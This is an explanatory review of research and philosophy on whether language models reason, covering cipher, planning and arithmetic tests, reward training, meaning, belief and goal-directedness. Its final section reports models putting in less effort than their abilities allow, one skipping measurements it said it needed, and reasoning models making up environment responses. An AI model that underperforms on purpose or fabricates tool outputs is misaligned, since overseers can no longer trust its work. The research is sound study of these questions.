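The factor P(cipher text | message) measures how well a message fits the cipher text, and P(message) measures how common the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, only one message fits, so it doesn't matter how common that message is. An imperfect decoder finds several candidates and favors the common ones. Suppose the letters seem to fit "Annathon" 30 times better than "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 100 times more common. The model will then write "Annabeth", as GPT-4 did in one of the tests.

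McCoy and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was failing because it reads tokens instead of letters. It could spell 99.9 per cent of a list of 1,000 words, so this was not the cause. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order 80 per cent of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32 per cent of the time. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82 and 80 per cent), so sorting backwards was not the problem in itself. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common on the Web as mentions of the reverse, while the two orders for numbers are about equally common.

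These tests used simple prompts without a chain of thought, and McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its steps, and its average accuracy across shifts rose to 32 per cent.

OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason with a chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, GPT-4 had scored 76 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3 per cent from the second letters, while o1 scored 100 and 99.9. But o1 used far more tokens for the second letters, and a gap between common and rare versions of the sorting task reappeared when the researchers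 made it harder. o1 also still decoded likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones, scoring 92 per cent on the most likely and 47 per cent on the least.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reproduces an answer in which GPT-4o both follows a procedure and shows a bias towards familiar text. The model correctly described how to decode a Caesar cipher, then decoded "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, as "ranker zlmqwe". Counting back three letters gives "rakibo zlmqwe". The model decoded the second word correctly, although it is gibberish, but apparently replaced the first with an English word that starts with the same two letters.

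*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that gives models written strategies for a task. The method helped most with the uncommon shifts, possibly because the strategies explained what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. It also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting.

The knowledge-store account correctly predicted which shifts and messages would be hard, but it explains less well why models improve when they write out the steps. Writing out the steps does not give a model more examples of rare shifts, so the extra correct answers must come from applying a method.

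### Planning problems in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the plan is to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B and stack B on A.

The test set *PlanBench* (2022), from Kambhampati's group, includes Blocksworld and versions of it in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the actions, objects and relations. In a disguised version, the four actions might be called "feast", "succumb", "attack" and "overcome", and the plan would begin "feast A from B, succumb A". Only the names change, and an ordinary planning program handles both versions identically, so the disguise adds no logical difficulty.

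Early models solved almost none of the disguised problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), models of the GPT-3 generation found the best plan for at most 8 of 600. A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, which had only three to five blocks. Conventional models solved at most a few per cent of the disguised ones. These results were the group's main evidence for "approximate retrieval".

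The results changed with reasoning models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), also by Kambhampati's group, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. Its accuracy on plain problems fell quickly as the problems got larger.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test, with 360 newly generated problems from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row of the table, is a conventional planning program that won one of the competition's tracks.

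| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro probably didn't do well on the disguised problems because it recognised the original domains. Its chain of thought shows that it consistently recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its performance, the disguise should have lowered its score more in the domains it did not recognise. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

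This is strong evidence for the reasoning claim, since random strings leave little for a model to match except the structure of the problem. Every model still did worse without familiar words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a much longer chain of thought to compensate. The competition domains are public, so developers could have trained their models on similar problems, possibly including disguised ones. That would make the result less impressive, but a model would still need to work out hundreds of steps for a new arrangement of objects.

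Language models have improved more at some planning skills than at others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some asked which actions were currently possible, or what would happen after a given action. Others asked whether a situation could ever arise, or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point.

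The results fitted a statistical model with two separate abilities better than one with a single ability. In this statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 per cent chance on one part and a 20 per cent chance on the other would be right 18 per cent of the time.

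Larger models and longer chains of thought improved the ability to follow actions step by step. They did little for the ability to judge what is possible across everything a search might cover, even when the models kept files of the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found. The study did not include the largest models, so this weakness may not apply to a system like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

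### School problems with new numbers or an irrelevant clause

GSM8K is a popular collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and many models were probably trained on some of its test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also included versions with extra steps, and others with an added clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

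In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the total. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
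|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(The figures for Gemma and Llama are for the versions trained to follow instructions.)

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Their tests with changed numbers are weak evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated these tests with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The 5,000 new questions come from just 100 originals, so a few templates that are unusually hard for a model can shift its average. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not account for this in their analysis. They acknowledge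 that their results would not be significant under another research group's assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions.

The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for that, the effect remained significant in only about four of the eight models. Rewording the worked examples in the prompt, or asking for a short computer program instead of a written solution, made the effect disappear in most of the eight.

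Adding an irrelevant clause, by contrast, lowered scores by far too much to put down to chance, and Długosz and colleagues did not test this part of the study. Most models did not recover even when shown eight worked solutions to versions of the same question without the misleading clause. In one example, o1-preview was asked to add up a shopping bill and took 10 per cent off because the question mentioned that prices had been lower last year.

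Readers normally assume that every detail in a question is relevant, so some people would also subtract the small kiwis. Without people's scores on the same questions, we can't say how much of the fall in scores is specific to language models. But someone who understood the shopping question would be unlikely to use last year's prices, so the mistake looks like a learned habit of using every number in the calculation.

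Later reasoning models are also distracted by irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added irrelevant documents and old chat messages to prompts. The more the added text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. A model can apply a procedure correctly and still be bad at choosing which facts to use. Training that rewarded models for ignoring the distractions improved their accuracy, so the weakness is not permanent.

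### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The same procedure works for any number of disks, so the puzzle is well suited to testing whether a model has a general method.

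The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without a chain of thought. The models did better without one on easy puzzles and better with one on medium puzzles. On hard puzzles, they failed completely either way. The models using a chain of thought also wrote less as the puzzles went beyond what they could solve, although one might expect them to write more.

A reply published the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's researchers included such cases and marked the models wrong. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that some of the puzzles were unsolvable, so the results on those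 puzzles should be discarded.

The reply also objected to the scoring of long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p and cannot correct its mistakes, its chance of getting all T tokens right is pᵀ. Even with p = 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens has only a 37 per cent chance of being perfect. Very long answers may also exceed a model's token limit. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which at five tokens per move is more than 160,000 tokens. The planning study limited Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to 65,536 tokens.

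The same formula shows how a small, constant error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. It would solve the puzzle 88 per cent of the time with 7 disks, 36 per cent with 10 and less than 2 per cent with 12. The success rate falls this quickly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Failure on large puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the method.

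The surviving evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Apple's paper. The models could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for thousands of steps, which a short computer program can do without error. They also stopped early on hard puzzles, which errors in individual moves do not explain. The limit on length, Kambhampati's "inference horizon", may still exist, but it has moved a long way. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729.

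### Problems designed to resist recall

An altered problem is still partly familiar, so other researchers write new problems and try to keep them secret. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. The foundation reported a best score of 0.50 per cent at release and 62.7 per cent on its standard harness in September.

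FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch declared it saturated in September 2026, meaning the strongest models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

If the problems are new to the model, high scores on tests like these show that it isn't just retrieving stored answers. It is hard to guarantee that the problems stay secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. Even if the problems leaked, we would still need to explain how the model gets the answers right without having trained on solutions.

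The scores do not show how the model found its answers. A developer can build thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and a new game may then differ little from a familiar one. A quick rise from almost zero could come from this training, better general reasoning or both. The harness may also have helped, since a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to keep track of what it has already tried. The scores are also no evidence that a model has goals of its own, because the game sets the aim of winning.

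The knowledge-store account predicts that language models will fail on problems far from their training data. This prediction can be tested only if the account's defenders can identify such problems in advance. Otherwise, whenever a model succeeds on new problems, they can reply that the problems were closer to the training data than they looked. Many people would have said beforehand that research mathematics and games without instructions were far from the training data.

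### Whether training with rewards adds reasoning

Most of the recent improvement on these tests came with models trained with rewards for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new reasoning or makes models more reliable at using abilities they already had.

Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving each model many attempts at every problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

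1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, and training raises that to 50 per cent. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but both models are almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training had added new reasoning, the trained model should also solve problems that the base model fails in all 1,024 attempts.

Training with rewards raised the success rate on single attempts, but when both models had many attempts, the base model generally solved as many problems or more. This suggests that rewards mostly make good solutions more frequent among those the base model could already produce. The result agrees with Kambhampati's view that such training turns the results of guessing and checking into answers the model can retrieve.

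Lucky guesses could make the base model look better than it is. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some mathematical solutions by hand and used programming problems, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the result for ordinary training but argues that it is not inevitable. In ordinary training, a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are the problems that would require new reasoning. A curriculum is meant to address this by starting with easier problems and building up to hard ones. The paper reports that a model trained this way can outperform its base model even when both have many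 attempts.

The distinction also matters less for long problems. A model that chose each step of a 200-step plan correctly 90 per cent of the time would produce the whole plan about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Even if the model could be said to have the ability already, nobody could draw it out by sampling. GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised planning problems and GPT-5 solved 152, a jump that Corrêa and colleagues think probably came from training for reasoning. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

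Neither answer would refute the claim that models reason. A base model that occasionally writes a correct program for a new problem has already computed something it did not store. If Yue and colleagues are right, that ability comes mostly from pretraining on human text, and training with rewards makes it reliable enough to use.

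## Philosophical arguments about lookup tables, libraries and belief

Researchers who test a model with altered problems judge it by its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether answers alone could ever show that a machine thinks, whether a model's sentences mean anything, and whether it believes or knows what it writes.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges are too easy to fool. His example was a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. According to Millière and Buckner, language models now reliably pass short, controlled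 Turing tests.

Block therefore considered a stricter definition that doesn't depend on a judge, under which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described an unintelligent machine that meets it. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and a typist can produce only so many in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

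The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that the capacity to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces the behaviour also matters.

Block accepts that a system could be intelligent without human-like processing, as Martians with quite different minds could be. He also holds that if a machine's designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own rather than theirs. His argument excludes systems that merely echo someone else's thinking, like a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

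Block could not say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires. Millière and Buckner describe a helpful distinction by Nicholas Shea between two kinds of computation. Some computations depend on particular content, such as learning to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others apply the same procedure to any content, such as inferring B from "if A then B" and "A". Block's machine only matches strings, which is the simplest procedure of the second kind, and gets everything else from its list.

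Real networks do both. Millière and Buckner cite a transformer that learned to follow chains of variables in simple programs, whatever the variables and values were. They also cite evidence that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is false. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

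Some philosophers set a higher standard for reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that someone who draws an inference must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If models never take premises to justify conclusions, they don't reason in his sense, even if they compute conclusions they have not stored.

### Why the size of the table matters

Block's machine only had to be possible in principle, but a language model has a limited number of parameters. Suppose a person chooses each remark from just 1,000 options, and the table holds one reply for each possible conversation so far. It needs 1,000 replies for the first exchange, a million for the second, a trillion for the fourth and 10³⁰ for the tenth.

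The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would run out of room by the fourth exchange, when the table would contain about 35 replies for every bit the model can store. Even if the model could use every bit of its file, the table would have nearly eight replies per bit.

A model that replies sensibly in most of these conversations can't have a separate entry for each, so it must use the same stored information in many of them. Behaviour can therefore rule out a lookup table, but only when combined with a limit on the model's size.

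This argument works only if the tester chooses from a wide enough range of conversations. A table of a few billion common exchanges might satisfy many ordinary users. The argument also doesn't show that the model has one general method, since the model could combine many local rules, as the networks trained on Othello and taxi routes seem to do.

### How new sentences can inherit meaning

If language models have no intentions, as the cultural-technology view holds, it is hard to explain why their sentences mean anything. The words in a printed book mean something because an author meant something by them, but models also write sentences that no author has written.

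In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the cultural-technology view, which they call "bibliotechnism", against this objection. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. A photocopy of the word refers to him too, even if the page blew into a faulty copier and was copied by accident, because a chain of causes connects the copy to the biographer's original. The photocopy has *derivative* meaning, while the biographer's word has *basic* meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce.

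They then apply this idea to simple statistical models of text. The simplest picks words at random from a collection of human writing. Each word it copies keeps its meaning, but the words together do not form a meaningful sentence. Even if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it would be an accident, like wind blowing sand into the shape of letters. At the other extreme, a model that chose each word based on the previous 999 would mostly copy whole passages, so its sentences would be as meaningful as a photocopier's.

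Neither of these models shows how a *new* sentence could inherit meaning. To show this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has thought it before. The program takes the name from one place and the sentence structure from another.

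Grammatical structure alone does not make a sentence meaningful. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical, but it is nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models also inherit *intelligibility* from their training text. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always write intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. If so, a model's new sentences can have derivative meaning without the model meaning anything by them.

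This is a good defence of the cultural-technology view as a theory of meaning, but it does not settle the claim about reasoning, because a system could compute a correct plan and still express it in words whose meaning is only derivative.

### The problem of new names

The second half of the same paper presents a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

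"Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think it plausible that nobody had used the name for him in GPT-4's training text, although they could not check. If they are right, the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

A defender of the cultural-technology view might say that the name gets its reference from the description around it, since phrases like "Committee of Public Safety" already refer to things. But a description can give the name its reference only if the name stands for whoever fits the description. When a person writes such a text, the name stands for whoever fits because the writer intends it to.

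Lederman and Mahowald also propose a second task, in which a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names parts of it and then describes the picture using those names. Success would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have referred to the parts before the picture existed. They did not test models on this task, but they expect that models can do it, partly because earlier research found that GPT-4 could name and manipulate parts of pictures it had drawn with code. They also ask what would follow if models succeeded.

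The Robespierre example also needs more testing, because one conversation doesn't show that GPT-4 had chosen Robespierre when it first wrote "Marion Starlight". It might have begun with a vague description of a French revolutionary that fit Robespierre only once it added details. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers could look for a representation of Robespierre at the made-up name, then change it and see whether the later facts changed too. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method when they found that Claude had chosen a rhyme in advance.

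### Four places to look for a human intention

If the new name refers to Robespierre but the model has no intentions, then some person's intentions must link the name to him. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources of these intentions and raise a doubt about each.

- **Human feedback during post-training.** Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that people who rate a model's responses give it a standard of truth, which connects its words to the world. But base models, which have had no such feedback, also seem to write meaningful text. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that they could introduce new names well enough for those names to have an equal claim to meaning.
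- **The model's creators.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. A developer might similarly intend a model's words to have their normal meanings. But suppose one team builds a model to measure the probabilities of sentences and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's words meant anything.
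- **The user who writes the prompt.** The user may intend the invented name to refer to whoever the description fits best. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program could feed a model random prompts and happen to produce the one about a historical person. They think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything.
- **The reader.** In earlier work, Cappelen and Dever suggested that words can be meaningful because of how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. But a sentence that the wind writes in sand is just as easy to read as one that a person writes, and only the second is meaningful. The theory would have to explain the difference without mentioning the writer's beliefs or intentions.

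The reply about random prompts is the weakest. In the first half of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that words drawn at random do not form a meaningful sentence, even when they look like one. By that standard, the random prompt is not a request, and a defender of the cultural-technology view could deny that the invented name in the response refers to anyone.

A defender could also accept that most of a model's text is meaningful but deny that the new names in it are. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge this option and object only that it conflicts with how things appear.

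Other philosophers have proposed ways for a model to refer without having beliefs or intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention to use a name as others have used it, because developers build models to continue patterns in human text. This works for "Shakespeare", but an invented name has no earlier use to continue. Pepp addresses new names more directly, suggesting that a model might have a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind without full beliefs or intentions about it. Mallory argues instead that a model's text is literally meaningless, but that readers can learn from it by treating it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe.

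### From explaining behaviour to attributing beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation of the Robespierre example is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts the model's later answers. If someone asks where Marion Starlight was born, for example, the model should answer Arras.

Interpretationists hold that something has beliefs and intentions as long as attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. The explanation must be simpler than its rivals and make accurate predictions about a wide range of situations, including ones that have not happened. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than explaining the fall by gravity, and it predicts less. But using the biology of someone's cells to explain why they bought a coffee would be far more complicated than saying they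 wanted one, and would not predict enough extra to justify the added complexity.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They do not claim to have shown that interpretationism is true, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much credence one gives it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that interpretationism is true. For them, the new names raise the probability that models have these attitudes from 50 per cent to 80 per cent if it is true, and leave it at 10 per cent if it is false. Their overall probability then rises from 18 per cent to 24 per cent.

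Millière and Buckner describe this argument as a way to extend the cultural-technology view, but in the original paper it challenges that view, which denies that models have any intentions.

The argument also needs a stronger comparison. Lederman and Mahowald compare explaining the output by the model's supposed intention with explaining it by the details of how the model works, which would be hopelessly complicated. But someone who accepts Shalizi's account of prompting could offer another simple explanation, that the model is continuing a text in which Robespierre has a made-up name. This also predicts "Arras", as does the character account, on which any intention belongs to a character the model is producing.

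Block's machine is a problem for interpretationism. He suggests that the programmers might choose replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. The best simple explanation of those replies would mention Aunt Bertha's beliefs and wishes, so an interpretationist seems committed to saying that a machine searching a list has those beliefs and wishes. An interpretationist could avoid this by adding a condition about how the system works inside, but then a good explanation of its behaviour would no longer be enough to show that it has beliefs.

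### What other theories of belief require

Someone who thinks beliefs are particular kinds of internal state would not yet accept Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion. They could agree that something inside the model connects "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre, but would want to know what it is and what it does.

Most such theories require an internal state to carry information that the system uses, as Othello-GPT's representation of the board does. According to Millière and Buckner, something must also determine whether the state is correct or incorrect. If both flies and bees trigger a state in a frog's brain, we need a reason to say that the state means "fly" and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it means "fly or bee" and is always right. Many philosophers answer that evolution selected the state for detecting flies. Training might play the same role for a language model, though it is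 controversial whether learning to predict text gives internal states the function of representing anything beyond text.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that, to count as belief-like, a model's representation should be accurate, be consistent with its other such representations, be readable in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. They argue that current methods of measuring beliefs in models do not meet this standard. In one test, classifiers trained to detect whether a model represented statements as true did worse than chance when those statements were negated. The classifiers had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This failure of measurement doesn't show that models have no beliefs.

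Some rivals of interpretationism would also accept the evidence of new names. Lederman and Mahowald note that if attributing beliefs to a model explains its behaviour well, functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, will also count this as some evidence that it has beliefs. Those who doubt that models have beliefs may still accept the example as evidence of internal representations.

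Even if GPT-4 intended to use the name for Robespierre, that would only weakly support the claim about goals. The user asked for an invented name, and the intention may not have lasted beyond the conversation. Patrick Butlin, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, distinguishes having goals from having desires. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language agents don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals.

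### Whether a store can know anything

People often say that a language model "knows" the capital of France, though they wouldn't usually say this of an encyclopaedia. Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul propose that language models have *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to do certain tasks. They also suggest that models may acquire some *worldly knowledge*, the kind that people have, which draws on an understanding of real things and what causes what. On their account, a model that gives appropriate answers may have learned the structure of a task, which may in turn reflect the structure of the world.

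Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reply that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not good at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They argue that a language model is also a tool, which performs its users' tasks and has none of its own.

A map is a better comparison for the weights than for the running model, because a map doesn't produce a route. An abacus is closer to the running model, but a person has to carry out each step of the calculation. Being a tool doesn't rule out having knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog can know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog also has its own needs, but then their argument would depend on whether models have needs rather than on whether they are tools.

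Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction can produce an understanding of causes. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red, can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside or what would change them. People learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference it makes. Goddu and colleagues also object to Yildirim and Paul's term "instrumental knowledge", because psychologists use "instrumental" for knowledge that people and animals gain from the results of their own actions.

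The orbit experiment fits this argument, because a network that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly did badly when researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on them. But much of the text that language models learn from describes the results of interventions such as experiments, repairs and medical treatments. A model can learn from those descriptions that turning off a traffic light would end the pattern on the wall, without ever having turned anything off. Whether this counts as understanding causes or only repeating what people have said depends on how well the model handles interventions that no one has described.

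The argument is also weaker for systems that do more than predict text. A coding agent acts and observes the results, which is how Goddu and colleagues say people and animals acquire instrumental knowledge. They would probably object that the agent does not care whether the program works. The objection is reasonable if knowledge requires having something at stake, but Yildirim and Paul define knowledge in a way that requires only abilities.

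A more basic objection to the idea that a language model knows about the world is that it can at best think about words. According to Millière and Buckner, Stoljar and Zhang argue that a model's evidence is all about words, such as how probable the word "bananas" is in a given context, and that it would be irrational to draw conclusions about bananas from this evidence alone. Their argument assumes that a model's internal states represent only text. If some of them represent bananas, as other philosophers argue they can after post-training, the model has more to draw on than facts about words.

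## Experiments on goals, preferences and character

Researchers can measure how far a system behaves as if it had a goal without first settling what a goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this based on interpretationism. Under its definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict what it does.

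### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. The assumed goal gives each action a utility, here +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The prediction is that the mouse takes each action with probability

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β is how reliably the mouse picks the better action. Researchers choose the β that predicts best, take the average of ln P over the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the score of a predictor that treats all moves as equally likely.

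Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With the best β, the prediction matches that rate, and the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. Goal-directedness is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random. It is also 0.69 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

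MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on small programs that move around a grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made a program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for a perfect program also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it.

They did not test language models, but they point out a problem for anyone who does. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal can be "produce exactly these outputs", so scoring a language model on its own text would reveal very little. The goal has to concern something the text brings about, such as a program that passes its tests.

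### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not have tried very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A weak model can still score 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow.

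In one of their tasks, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size.

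Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

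The models ranked in roughly the same order on tasks that required measuring, planning an arrangement, or building one despite random interference, so the score seems to reflect something about the model as well as the task. But every task involved stacking blocks, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these models kept making up the environment's responses.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. A person might respond the same way, but so would a system that only continues text, because in text, half-hearted work usually follows a remark that the work doesn't matter. Everitt and colleagues also measured only goals that the prompt supplied, so a high score would show that a model is good at pursuing its user's goal, but not that it has goals of its own. Developers may also have trained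 the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block sixteen times.

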